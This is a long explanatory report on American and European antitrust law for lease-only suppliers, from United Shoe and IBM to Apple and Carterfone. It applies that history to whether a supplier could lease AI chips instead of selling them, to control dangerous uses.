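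Wyzanski required United to sell machines mainly to increase competition, and secondarily to give shoe manufacturers more choice. Some of the machines United sold would eventually be resold second-hand and compete with its new ones. Rivals could also buy a machine to study.

Judge Wyzanski refused the government's request to divide United into three companies because United made all its machines in one plant in Beverly. He also declined to ban leasing, because some small factories could not have afforded to buy machines and United's competitors would still have been free to lease theirs. Kaysen had recommended allowing only sales. According to Wiley and colleagues, Wyzanski changed his mind after reading his draft to his wife. She asked why a customer who wanted to lease should not be able to if the terms were economically equivalent, and he had no answer.

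The government wanted United to make buying more attractive than leasing. Wyzanski thought that rule would require a court to recheck the figures whenever interest rates changed or a new machine came out. He chose a weaker rule that left United some room to favour leasing, but he kept the power to modify the decree if United took advantage of it.

The Supreme Court affirmed his judgment in a single sentence in 1954. The decree required both sides to report on its effects after ten years, and the government then asked for stronger measures. The Supreme Court ruled in the government's favour in 1968. In a settlement the following year, United agreed to sell enough assets to cut its market share to a third, and to license more of its patents.

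### Did Wyzanski condemn lease-only supply itself?

The Supreme Court answered this question, also in 1968, in a lawsuit brought by one of United's customers. Hanover Shoe, a shoe manufacturer, had sued United in 1955 for the difference between the rent it had paid and what it would have cost to own the machines. Hanover relied on a rule that lets private plaintiffs use a judgment in a government antitrust case as initial proof that the defendant broke the law, and it offered no convincing evidence of its own. Because Hanover's loss came from United's refusal to sell, it would have had no case if Wyzanski had condemned only particular lease clauses.

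The decree seemed to favour United. Its paragraph on the unlawful means of monopolisation listed leases with a ten-year term, a full-capacity clause, deferred payment charges or bundled repair, but not the refusal to sell. The order to offer machines for sale came in a separate paragraph, and a court may order a remedy that goes beyond the original offence.

Justice White, writing for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, considered Wyzanski's findings and opinion as well as the decree. Wyzanski had written that if leasing continued without an option to buy, United would "still be able to monopolize that market". Wyzanski already planned to remove the objectionable clauses when he wrote this, so White inferred that the refusal to sell must itself have contributed to the monopoly. White also cited United's brief in the 1954 appeal, which described the lease-only policy as evidently the trial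 court's basic objection to the system.

Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter, thought the majority was deciding what it would have held in 1953. He believed White had taken the sentence about continued leasing out of context, because Wyzanski was answering United's complaint that a duty to sell would be unfair when its competitors had none. Stewart also had evidence from Wyzanski himself. When United asked him to clarify his decree during the Hanover case, Wyzanski told the government's lawyers that "the government never contended, and I never ruled" what the Hanover trial judge had supposed.

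Stewart was probably right about what Wyzanski meant to decide, but the majority's reading fits the findings better. Even without their objectionable clauses, the leases would have left no second-hand market and no machines for competitors to buy and study. The majority's reading also became law. It applies to a firm that already has monopoly power, and White did not suggest that a smaller company must sell its machines.

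The trial court had awarded Hanover about $4.2 million, including interest, after tripling its losses. The Supreme Court upheld that method for a slightly shorter period, with damages running from July 1939, more than 13 years before Wyzanski's ruling. United argued that it had relied on the 1918 decision. The Court answered that the 1918 justices had found no illegal dominance, that a 1922 opinion had explained their decision as one about patent rights, and that the patents on the major machines had since expired. Yet Wyzanski had written that before 1945 there was no significant reason to think United was breaking the law, so a dominant lessor could owe triple damages for years in which its policy had seemed lawful.

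United also argued that Hanover had lost nothing if it had passed the higher cost on to its shoe buyers. The Court refused to consider this, partly because someone who bought a single pair would have little reason to sue, so the monopolist would keep the money.

### The economists' objections

Wiley and colleagues would abandon the rule against lease-only monopoly. They argue that customers liked leasing because it spread the cost, included good service and let them pay less when they made fewer shoes. All 45 manufacturers in Wyzanski's sample preferred leasing. This is strong evidence that United had to offer leases, but weaker evidence that it had to refuse sales. The courts in Hanover's case found that the company would have bought its machines and could have borrowed the money at between 2% and 2.5% a year. Hanover had a financial interest by then in saying it would have bought, but the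 low interest rate shows that not every manufacturer needed United to finance its machines.

The critics also say that a ten-year lease shuts out rivals no more than a sale does, because the customer already has a machine either way. In their model, customers expect a rival to arrive, so they pay less at the start. But the comparison is less convincing for United's actual customers, because an owner who switched could sell the old machine, while a lessee had to pay to return it and might not know in advance exactly how much.

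Wiley and colleagues point out that a sale is in effect a lease for the whole life of the machine. The decree allowed sales and leases of up to five years, so it ruled out only the lengths in between, even though customers had asked for ten-year leases. Shorter leases would also have helped United keep its rents high if Coase's theory explained why it leased its machines, though the length of its leases suggests that the theory did not.

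Bundled repair is harder to judge. The leases did not stop a rival from hiring its own mechanics. Wiley and colleagues also warn that customers who pay separately for maintenance may buy too little of it, because the lessor bears part of the loss when a machine stands idle. But a newcomer with a handful of machines in several states could hardly match United's network of branch offices. Separate repair charges gave independent mechanics a chance to service both United's machines and the newcomer's.

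The critics' case is strongest on pricing. When United matched Compo's rate, manufacturers paid less, and a rule against such cuts would protect United's competitors at the manufacturers' expense. Wyzanski counted the differences in United's returns against it, but he left them out of his remedy because he did not want the court to regulate prices.

Wiley and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation for the full-capacity clause. United charged little for an idle machine, so without the clause a factory could have used a rival's machine every day and kept United's as a cheap spare. One of the companies that formed United had used the clause before the merger, and United was willing to waive it for a reasonable time while a customer tested a competing machine. But if United had been worried about idle machines, it would have objected just as much when a factory did the work by hand, and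 it did not. It also refunded customers when the competing machine left the factory, even though its own machine had earned less in the meantime.

The exit charge raises a similar problem. Wiley and colleagues call it inexplicably generous, and it was much less than the $335 in rent and return charges still due on the drilling machine. By Masten and Snyder's reasoning, the charge would have done no harm if it only replaced United's lost profit. That could explain why United charged less to a customer who took another United machine, since it would still collect rent. But United also charged only the ordinary $35 when a customer gave up an operation or went back to hand work, even though it lost rent in those cases.

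United's president testified that the full-capacity clause discouraged factories from bringing in competitors' machines, and its general manager also spoke of deterring their use. One could defend United's leniency as insurance for manufacturers whose shoes had gone out of fashion, but the executives' explanation is simpler.

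## What happened to other lease-only suppliers, and what is the law now?

Besides United Shoe, the American government challenged three large companies that leased machines and would not sell them: American Can, IBM and Xerox. American Can lost at trial in 1949. IBM settled in 1956 and Xerox in 1975, each by accepting a consent decree, which is an order the defendant agrees to without a contested ruling. A consent decree binds the company that signs it but sets no precedent for others. It is evidence of what the authorities objected to and what the company would accept to end the case.

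### American Can's closing machines

Closing machines seal the lids on filled cans. American Can sold cans and leased closing machines, which it refused to sell except abroad and in a few minor cases. In 1946 it owned 9,258 of the roughly 17,000 machines that canneries leased, or about 54%, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *United States v. American Can Co.* (1949).

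The government alleged that American used the machines to keep other can makers out. Until 1917 its leases barred customers from using the machines to close other companies' cans. American dropped that clause during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, but it still leased machines only to customers who bought its cans, and it made the lease and the can contract run for the same period. When the canner Hunt Brothers switched to Continental Can in 1943, it had already paid rent on its machines past the end of its contract with American. American feared that Hunt would use the machines to close Continental's cans, so it agreed to refund the unused rent.

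Judge George Harris held that this practice broke section 3 of the Clayton Act, even though the written leases no longer contained the condition. He also found that the leases, together with five-year contracts for all of a customer's cans, violated the Sherman Act. American charged less in rent than it spent supplying and servicing the machines, which left little business for the two independent firms that made such machines. Harris condemned the tie between cans and machines, but he did not rule that refusing to sell the machines was unlawful by itself.

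His final judgment in *United States v. American Can Company* (N.D. Cal. 1950) went further. It ordered American to sell its machines and to give customers "every available economic incentive to purchase". (Judge Wyzanski refused to order a similar preference for sales in the United Shoe case three years later.) For five years, American also had to lease machines to can users who bought their cans elsewhere. American thus lost its lease-only policy and much of its freedom to choose its lessees.

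Continental accepted a consent decree with similar terms, as Sheehan (1955) reported in *Continental Can's big push*. Both companies had to stop giving quantity discounts, which helped smaller can makers that could still offer them. After losing a 3% discount, the canner California Packing began installing about $5 million of equipment to make some of its own cans. Continental, which had also bought other packaging companies, increased its sales from 71% of American's in 1950 to 94% in 1954. These changes came mainly from the limits on discounts and long can contracts, so they are weak evidence of what the duty to sell machines achieved.

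### IBM's duty to sell

IBM leased tabulating machines, which sorted and added up data stored as holes in cards. In its 1952 complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that IBM refused to sell the machines, charged a single price for rent and repairs, and limited how customers could use the machines and what they could attach to them. IBM denied the main allegations. The case, *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation*, ended before anyone had testified, when the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered a consent decree in 1956. The decree also covered computers, which IBM had begun to lease in 1953.

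| | American Can, 1950 | IBM, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the order | Ruling after a trial | Settlement, with no admission |
| Duty to sell | All closing machines, for ten years | Every standard machine in production, with no end date |
| Highest price for a machine already on lease | Normally ten times its yearly rent, less 4% for each year since its last overhaul if the customer took it as it stood | Price of a new one, less 10% for each year of age; a quarter of the new price after eight years |
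| Length of contracts | One year for contracts covering a customer's needs for cans | One-year leases, or longer ones that the customer could end after a year at three months' notice |
| Used machines | No paying above market value for trade-ins | No buying back except as a trade-in or credit; dealers to get the chance to buy these |
| Control over use | No removing a machine because the customer used a rival's cans or equipment | No requiring customers to disclose what they used a standard machine for |

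Suppose an IBM machine cost $100,000 new. A customer who had leased one for five years could buy it for at most $50,000. If IBM later took a machine of that age in trade, it had to offer the machine to second-hand dealers for no more than $42,500. IBM also had to pay its salesmen at least as well for selling a machine as for leasing one.

The ban on asking about use would cause the most difficulty for a supplier that leased AI chips for safety. Suppliers often ask what the service is for as part of a know-your-customer check, and under this clause a lessor could not insist on an answer. The decree also barred IBM from controlling customers' experiments with its machines or the devices they attached, except where these would make maintenance substantially more expensive. It made no exception for dangerous uses, presumably because nobody in 1956 thought a tabulating machine could be used dangerously.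 A modern court could add such an exception, but a supplier that lost or settled a similar case could not count on keeping its controls.

Wiley and colleagues note that most IBM customers kept renting. The option to buy could still matter to them, because other companies were now able to buy IBM machines and compete with IBM by renting them out. Wiener, writing in the trade press, credits the decree with establishing independent businesses that leased and traded IBM equipment. The duty to sell lasted for decades. It was still partly in force after January 1996, according to the U.S. District Court that later reviewed it. In July 1996, IBM and the government agreed to phase out the remaining terms over five years.

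Crandall and Elzinga (2002), in *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, doubt that the decree did much for competition. IBM's share of punched-card sales fell from an alleged 90% to 53% by 1962, but its share of installed computers rose steadily after 1955 and its profits stayed high. These facts are compatible with Wiener's account. Dealers in used IBM computers can hold down the price of IBM's new ones, but they do little for rival manufacturers because the machines they handle are still IBMs.

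The record after the United Shoe decree was also mixed. By 1963 shoe factories had bought about 53,000 machines that they or others had leased, a second-hand market had developed, and United's share of revenue had fallen from about 85% to 62%. Yet United's average rents rose. Crandall and Elzinga suspect that the company kept prices high to attract competitors and avoid a harsher order when the court reviewed the decree. Both economists disclose that they had consulted for Microsoft on antitrust matters, and their explanation for United's falling share is hard to test. The rise in rents is stronger evidence against the expectation that a duty to sell makes machines cheaper.

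### Xerox's settlement

Xerox built its business by renting out office copiers and charging for each copy. In 1973 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of monopolising the copier market through its patents, pricing plans and leasing policy, among other practices. Xerox settled in 1975. Wiley and colleagues point out that the Commission's decree lists "a lease only policy" among the company's violations, but no judge had tested that charge.

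The most important part of the order required Xerox to license its copier patents to competitors on easy terms. Over the following years, Japanese manufacturers took much of the market for small copiers. They had cheaper designs as well as access to the patents, so their success is weak evidence about the effect of leasing.

### The limits that courts set in 1987

Private plaintiffs later tried to use the United Shoe precedent against other lessors. In *Williamsburg Wax Museum v. Historic Figures*, a museum challenged a supplier that leased historical wax figures but would not sell them. In *Souza v. Estate of Bishop*, homeowners in Hawaii sued landowners who leased them the land under their houses and kept ownership of it. The plaintiffs lost both cases on appeal in 1987.

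In 1987, the two appeals courts declined to treat leasing as unlawful by itself. United had combined its refusal to sell with ten-year terms, a full-capacity clause and exit charges, and neither plaintiff had shown a comparable set of restrictions. These rulings narrow the precedent but could not overturn the U.S. Supreme Court's 1968 decision for Hanover Shoe. A plaintiff today would still cite that decision, and a lessor would rely on the 1987 rulings in response.

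### How a court would analyse the policy today

American courts now usually follow the steps that the federal appeals court in Washington set out in its 2001 decision against Microsoft. The plaintiff must first prove that the firm has monopoly power, normally by showing that it has a dominant share of a market that is hard to enter. Next, the plaintiff must show that the firm's conduct harmed competition and not just a competitor, since a good product can also harm competitors. The firm can then offer a business justification, such as lower costs or a better service. If the justification is genuine, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

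A case against United would be harder to bring today than in 1953, when United had to prove that it owed its position to merit. Under the Microsoft test, the plaintiff must prove harm to competition before the firm has to justify its conduct. United might still lose because of its exit charges and its executives' testimony about the full-capacity clause. A lessor with one-month leases and no exit charge would be in a much better position.

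Monopoly power can also disappear while a case is pending. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, Facebook's owner, in a case the Federal Trade Commission had brought five years earlier. He found that the Commission had not proved Meta still held a monopoly, given its competition with TikTok and YouTube. A chip designer facing new sellers such as Google and Amazon could also argue that it no longer holds a monopoly.

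Courts are more reluctant to intervene when a firm is accused of refusing to help its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken the Sherman Act by giving rival telephone companies poor access to its network. It reasoned that a duty to share would discourage investment and require judges to set prices and terms. The Court also confirmed that charging a high price is not an offence by itself. A firm whose leases only helped it avoid the price cuts that Coase described could therefore argue that it had excluded nobody.

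The main exception comes from a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen. The owner of three of the town's four ski areas ended a joint pass with the fourth, then refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets for a pass of its own. According to Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, the court reduced this exception to three conditions early in the Facebook case. The firm must have dealt with the rival before, voluntarily and presumably at a profit. It must still sell the product to similar customers. And it must have given up short-term profit for no conceivable reason except to exclude the rival. Slawson expects suits against compute suppliers to be very difficult to win under this test, because a supplier can nearly always think of another reason.

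A lease-only policy is partly a refusal to deal, since the supplier will not sell, and partly a set of terms for the customers it does supply. That distinction mattered in April 2025, when Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology. Google relied on *Trinko*, but she treated the case as one about restrictions on Google's own customers, which *Trinko* does not protect. By that reasoning, a lessor would struggle to defend a full-capacity clause as a refusal to help rivals. A bare refusal to sell would be easier to defend, although Hanover Shoe successfully challenged one.

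The remedies have changed less than the legal test. In December 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search, limited its contracts for default placement on phones and browsers to one year. Judge Harris set the same limit on American Can's contracts for cans in 1949, so that customers could regularly look for another supplier.

### Is a rented chip a good or a service?

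American Can made less than half of the cans on the market, yet Judge Harris found that it had broken section 3 of the Clayton Act because its leases closed off a substantial share of the business. Section 3 requires a condition against using a competitor's goods, so a refusal to sell does not break it on its own. But Harris showed that a court may infer the condition from the lessor's conduct.

The section does not cover services, so remote access is harder to fit under it than a physical lease. The customer never takes possession of a chip and may not know which one it is using. The provider also supplies electricity, cooling, networking and repairs, so a court that asked what the contract was mainly for would probably say services.

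A customer could reply that some cloud contracts reserve whole, identified servers for months at a time, which looks like a lease of machinery that stays in the lessor's building. The IBM decree treated leasing as a separate business from IBM's "service bureaus", which processed customers' data on IBM machines for a fee. Cloud computing falls between the two, since the machine stays with the provider but the customer runs its own programs on it. The decree was a settlement under the Sherman Act, so it does not determine what the Clayton Act means.

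IBM had to move its service bureaus into a separate company, which could not use the IBM name or share employees with IBM. IBM could supply this company with machines only on the same terms and delivery schedules it gave other service bureaus. A similar order today would stop a chip designer from favouring its own cloud when chips are scarce, as Google does with its TPUs.

The Sherman Act still applies if remote access is a service, but the Microsoft court noted that an exclusive contract must usually close off roughly 40% to 50% of a market to violate section 1. A provider with a smaller share would therefore have more freedom over its terms than a company that leases out the same chips for use in a customer's building.

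### The European view

European law is stricter with dominant firms. In 1991 the European Commission fined Tetra Pak, which makes drinks cartons and the machines that fill them, 75 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). The EU courts upheld the decision in 1994 and 1996. Lawyers call the case *Tetra Pak II* because an earlier one concerned the company's patent licences. Tetra Pak held at least 90% of the market for equipment and cartons that keep milk and juice fresh without refrigeration.

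Tetra Pak's contracts resembled United's. Customers could use only Tetra Pak cartons on its machines and had to use its repair service. They needed permission to alter a machine, attach equipment to it or move it, and the company could inspect without warning. Some leases ran for as long as nine years, with much of the rent due at the start. Tetra Pak also sold machines, under contracts that contained many of the same restrictions. The Commission objected to the restrictions in both leases and sale contracts, so offering machines for sale did not resolve its objections.

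European law differs from American law in two ways that matter for a lease-only supplier. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids dominant firms from imposing unfair prices or trading conditions, so a policy that only kept rents high could be unlawful even if it excluded nobody. The duty to deal is also somewhat wider. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google might have abused its position by keeping another company's car-charging app off Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. The app's owner did not have to prove that it needed access to survive, because Google had built the system for other companies to use. Cloud companies also build much of their computing capacity for others to use.

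### Two suppliers under the test

A chip designer with a monopoly, which Nvidia might have, could face an antitrust suit if it stopped selling chips and only leased them. A plaintiff would argue that the change removes the supply of second-hand chips and makes cloud companies, which now rent out chips they own, lease them from the designer instead. Long lease terms, exit charges or a ban on using other chips would make the plaintiff's case much stronger. The Clayton Act would also apply if the chips were on customers' premises.

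The designer would have a good answer to any claim based on the Aspen case. It has sold chips to its rivals, so the first condition holds. But if it stopped selling chips altogether, the second condition would fail because no similar customer could still buy them, and the rivals could still lease. A designer that sold chips to favoured companies and leased them to everyone else would face more risk, because it would meet the second condition and would have to explain how it chose the buyers.

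Past sales would also make damages easier to calculate. A customer that could have bought a chip for $40,000, but had to lease it for five years at $12,000 a year, would pay $60,000 in rent. Leaving aside interest, repairs and resale value, it would lose $20,000 per chip, which American law would triple to $60,000. A customer with 1,000 chips could therefore claim $60 million. Hanover Shoe recovered the same kind of loss, and its case was harder to prove because United had never sold the machines in question.

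A cloud company that designs its own chip and has never sold it faces much less antitrust risk. Amazon, which has not yet sold its Trainium chip, is an example. It competes with Nvidia, so it has no monopoly in chips, and its share of cloud computing, which Slawson puts at 32% in 2023, is far too low to be a monopoly. Amazon also has no history of selling to rivals, and its service probably falls outside the Clayton Act.

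That protection comes mostly from its small share, since United had never sold its main machines either. If one cloud company became dominant, a court could compare its terms with American Can's, particularly if it rented scarce chips only to developers who also bought its storage or used its AI models. Slawson describes an even clearer case, in which a dominant cloud company with spare capacity stops serving every AI developer except its own partner.

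In either case, the supplier would have to justify its policy once a plaintiff had shown harm to competition. United cited its research and its repair service. A company that leased AI chips to control dangerous uses would cite safety, and the court would have to decide whether safety can count as a justification under antitrust law.

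## Has safety been accepted as a reason for keeping control?

Suppliers have often argued that a product would do harm if they didn't control how customers used it. Courts usually rejected that argument when a dominant company judged the danger for itself and used its judgement to shut out rivals. Apple won with a version of the argument in 2023, but Apple's reasoning would only partly help a company that leased AI chips. In two other American industries, the government judged the danger, and the law required either the supplier or the government to own what customers used.

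### IBM's punch cards

In the 1930s IBM leased its tabulating machines on condition that customers use only IBM's cards. Using another maker's card ended the lease. In *International Business Machines Corp. v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court considered IBM's technical reason for this condition. The machines read a card by making electrical contact through its holes. A card that was the wrong thickness or had a speck of carbon in it could cause contact in the wrong place and produce a false figure. Such errors could be serious and were hard to trace. IBM tested its own cards electrically and argued that defective cards would ruin the reputation of its machines.

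The US government had already made large quantities of its own cards, and they worked well in IBM's machines. IBM allowed this on the condition that the government pay 15% more rent. IBM's machines brought in about $9.7 million a year and its cards about $3.2 million, so a typical customer paid roughly $304 in rent for every $100 it spent on cards. A 15% increase would cost that customer $46, so it would save money only if it could make the same cards for less than $54. The government's willingness to pay the extra rent suggests that IBM charged far more for cards than they cost to make.

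IBM sold three billion cards a year, 81% of the total. It had also agreed with Remington Rand, its only competitor, that neither would sell cards to the other's customers. The Court held that the condition broke section 3 of the Clayton Act. IBM could still praise its own cards, warn customers about bad ones, or lease machines only to customers whose cards met its specifications. The Court did not decide whether the Act allowed any exception for a supplier protecting its reputation. Such an exception would not have covered IBM, because the condition's main benefit to IBM was removing competition, and nothing showed that milder methods would fail to protect its reputation.

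IBM was worried about wrong figures rather than injuries, but a company that leased chips for safety would similarly claim that customers left to choose for themselves would do damage. The U.S. Supreme Court also mentioned an earlier case that would help such a lessor, in which a petrol wholesaler had leased pumps to dealers on condition that they put only its petrol through them. This was lawful because the dealers could still buy and sell other brands. IBM's customers had no use for cards except in IBM machines, so IBM's condition shut other card makers out completely. A lessor that banned only dangerous uses of its own chips would be closer to the petrol wholesaler than to IBM.

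### Engineers who would not compete on price

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price for construction projects. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a group that thought competition was wrong for its industry had to persuade Congress to make an exception. Judge Wyzanski had given much the same answer in 1953 to United Shoe, which had argued that only a monopoly could afford its research.

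The Court's reasoning did not depend on whether cheap engineering was safe. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that many ordinary products, such as cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can hurt people if badly made. An exception for dangerous goods would leave little of the statute, and judges could not protect the public by granting monopolies to manufacturers.

The engineers had agreed not to compete, so the decision applies most directly to a pact in which several chip designers agree to stop selling chips for safety reasons. Its application to one designer that changes its own policy is less clear, and Apple later won partly because of that difference.

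### Hilti's nails

Hilti, a company based in Liechtenstein, makes nail guns that fire nails into concrete and steel. The guns need compatible nails and cartridge strips, which hold the explosive charges. Hilti held between 70% and 80% of the market for nails that fitted its guns. Two smaller companies, Eurofix and Bauco, also sold such nails in Britain. Hilti responded with tactics that included supplying its cartridge strips only to customers who also bought its nails. In 1987 the European Commission fined Hilti six million ecus for abusing a dominant position.

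Hilti appealed, arguing that its rivals' nails were dangerous and that it had a legal duty to protect users. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected this argument in 1991 (the judgment is on BAILII, a legal database). Britain had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, but Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The judges held that a dominant company should not act on its own to eliminate products that, "rightly or wrongly", it considers dangerous.

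Hilti replied that an official complaint would have hurt Eurofix and Bauco more than its own tactics did. The court did not accept this excuse. If the authorities had agreed with Hilti and banned the nails, the two companies would have lost nothing they had a right to. If the authorities had disagreed, Hilti could hardly have kept claiming that the nails were unsafe.

Hilti's evidence of danger also came late. At least one of the laboratory reports on the nails that it gave the court dated from January 1989, more than a year after the fine, and it had no independent studies from the years when it was restricting sales. The Commission added that Hilti had never written to either company about safety and had told its salesmen not to put criticism of rival nails in writing. It also found that Hilti had not taken even basic steps to warn customers. A sincerely worried company would probably have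 warned them somehow, even if it avoided written criticism for fear of a libel suit.

A milder safeguard already applied to another part of the system, the cartridge strips for Hilti's guns. According to the European Commission (1987), the patent licences that allowed Eurofix and Bauco to make these strips required them to take all reasonable precautions to make the strips safe and suitable. Hilti and Eurofix had agreed on that wording after Britain's patent office decided that the public interest justified a safety clause.

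### Apple's closed platform

In 2020 Apple allowed iPhone users to install apps only from its own App Store, and generally took a 30% commission on app sales and in-app purchases. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, wanted to run a competing store and sued. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld most of the trial judge's ruling for Apple.

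Epic had shown that Apple's rules harmed competition. Apple handled between 52% and 57% of mobile-game transactions, charged more than a competitive price and had earned operating margins above 75% for years. Few plaintiffs get past this first stage, at which courts have decided about 90% of comparable cases since 1977, according to figures the judges cited. Because Epic did, Apple had to justify its rules, and one of its justifications was security.

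Apple's staff review each app before customers can download it. They check that it matches its description and requests only the access it needs. For example, a reviewer would reject a noughts-and-crosses game that requested the user's health data, while an automatic scan for malicious code might let it through. The trial judge found some evidence that phones and computers with open systems had more malicious software.

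Epic and its supporters argued that security was a social aim, which antitrust law does not recognise. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because Apple was using security to attract customers. In surveys, between 50% and 62% of iPhone users said security and privacy were important to their choice of device. Epic's chief executive testified that he had bought an iPhone partly for this reason. The judges distinguished the engineers' case because Apple had not agreed with its rivals to stop competing. Customers who preferred an open system could buy an Android phone.

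Epic could still have won by proving that Apple could protect users with less restrictive rules. This court requires an alternative to be virtually as effective as the existing rule without costing significantly more. Epic pointed to Apple's Macs, whose owners can install software from anywhere on the internet. Developers can ask Apple to scan their Mac programs, and users see a warning if Apple has not scanned one. The judges found that scanning alone would miss attacks that a human reviewer could catch.

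Epic then suggested that Apple's reviewers could also approve apps for sale in other stores. The judges accepted that this would protect users just as well, since it kept all of Apple's checks. But they rejected the proposal because Epic had not explained how Apple would collect payment for developers' use of its technology. Safety alone would therefore not have preserved Apple's exclusive control over distribution.

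The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises the test as too demanding, because Apple already used the proposed system on its own computers. Epic Games argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that appeals courts disagree about whether an alternative may cost the defendant more. The Court declined to hear the case, so a chip lessor might face a different test in another part of the country.

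A company that leased AI chips would find Apple's argument harder to make, for two reasons. First, Apple's customers were paying for their own protection, whereas limits on dangerous AI would mostly protect other people, and a customer planning a cyberattack would pay to avoid them. The lessor might show that banks or hospitals prefer a supplier with strict checks, but that would justify offering such a service, not refusing to sell to everyone else. Second, Apple supplies about 15% of the world's smartphones, so its customers had alternatives, while a dominant chip lessor could not point to an open competitor of similar quality.

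The judges also left open whether a benefit in one market can excuse harm in another. Apple avoided the problem because trust in its phones increased app sales, the market where Epic had shown harm. A chip lessor would have to explain how, for instance, preventing an attack on a power grid improved competition in chips.

### Amazon's suspension of Parler

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosted Parler, a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend its account because Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline the following night. Parler sued and asked the court to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued.

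In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to order Amazon Web Services (AWS) to restore Parler's service. Parler relied on a contract term that gave customers 30 days to fix a breach, but the next term let AWS suspend or end the service immediately if the customer was breaking the agreement. Parler did not deny that some posts broke AWS's rules, and it admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence.

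Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. Rothstein found no evidence of any agreement. Parler complained that AWS had not suspended Twitter despite similar posts, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have suspended it.

Public safety came into the decision because a judge must consider the public interest when asked for an emergency order. Rothstein rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content. She did not have to decide whether safety can justify harm to competition. Parler had not accused AWS of monopolising a market, and she did not rule on its underlying claims.

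The ruling supports a cloud provider that cuts off one customer for an undisputed breach, under a contract that allows it. Parler also did not compete with AWS in cloud computing. Hilti, by contrast, had restricted every customer who wanted to use a rival's nails, whether or not anyone had been harmed. A policy of never selling chips would be even broader, because it would apply to all customers before any had broken a rule.

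### The telephone network after Carterfone

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and supplied the telephones. Customers could not attach equipment from anyone else. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals (1982), the local telephone company in Arizona had to provide all the equipment a customer needed, which gave it a monopoly. AT&T defended the ban on outside equipment as a way to protect the network that everyone's calls depended on.

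In 1959, Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone, which connected a telephone call to a two-way radio so that someone at an office could speak to a worker in a truck or on an oil rig. The operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and the device switched the radio on whenever the caller spoke. Carter had sold about 3,500 by 1966. The telephone companies warned customers that they could face penalties for using one.

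Carter sued under antitrust law. The judge sent the technical question to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated long-distance telephone service, because it had the expertise to judge whether such a device was harmful. AT&T told the FCC that it needed absolute control over every part of the system. It argued that if customers attached their own equipment, nobody would be clearly responsible for faults, and outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

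An FCC hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm. He would have allowed it but kept the general ban on outside devices, because he feared that others would seriously damage the network. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the whole ban because it kept out harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T could still bar equipment that caused actual harm and set reasonable technical standards. It could revise those standards if it improved the network, and owners of outdated equipment would have to adapt it or stop using it.

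The telephone companies argued that they had not known the Carterfone was harmless. The FCC called this irrelevant because the companies would have banned the device either way. A supplier that never examines whether a particular use is dangerous cannot easily claim that it forbade that use because it was dangerous.

AT&T kept much of its control for several more years by writing the new rules itself. Its revised terms let customers attach their own equipment, but only AT&T could supply the units that sent control signals, such as dialled numbers, into the network. Opponents complained to the FCC that this again banned devices whether or not they were harmful. AT&T also required customers to connect their equipment through a protective device that it supplied for an extra charge, which made rivals' telephones more expensive to use.

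State regulators mostly shared AT&T's concerns. In April 1973 they published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment, according to the website History of Computer Communications. The study may have described real faults, but the regulators had to get their data from AT&T, which hoped to see the Carterfone decision reversed and had the most to gain from a ban on such equipment.

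In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration system to replace AT&T's protective devices. A manufacturer had to show that its equipment met technical limits, for example on the voltage it sent down the line, and customers could then plug it in directly. Some states still wanted to restrict customers' equipment, but a federal appeals court sided with the FCC in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission*. Other companies were soon selling telephones, answering machines and modems in large numbers, and the network kept working. It had taken most of a decade after the Carterfone decision to establish standards that AT&T did not control.

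### Postage meters that customers may not own

American law still requires one machine, the postage meter, to be supplied only by lease. A meter prints proof that a business has paid for its mail, so a customer who tampered with one could print free postage. According to its *Requirements for Authority To Manufacture and Distribute Postage Evidencing Systems* (2006), the U.S. Postal Service regulates these systems to protect its revenue, and only companies it has authorised may supply them. Under its *Postage Evidencing System inventory control processes*, each provider must permanently keep title to its meters, except for those that the Postal Service buys or that go abroad.

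The controls are close to those in United Shoe's leases, but a public body wrote them and supervises their use.

| Control | Postal rules | United Shoe's lease |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Provider records every movement of each meter, by serial number, until it is scrap | Customer could use the machine only in the named factory |
| Inspection | Provider inspects meters on a schedule that the Postal Service approves | United's agents could inspect at any time |
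| Repair | Only in approved facilities under the provider's control | Customer had to buy all spare parts from United |
| Cut-off | Postal Service can require the provider to disable resetting (which adds postage) or remove the meter | United could end the lease and remove the machine |
| Loss or theft | Provider reports it within ten days | Not a main concern, since the machines were hard to steal |
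| End of life | Provider destroys the meter by an approved method, and officials may watch | Customer returned the machine to United |

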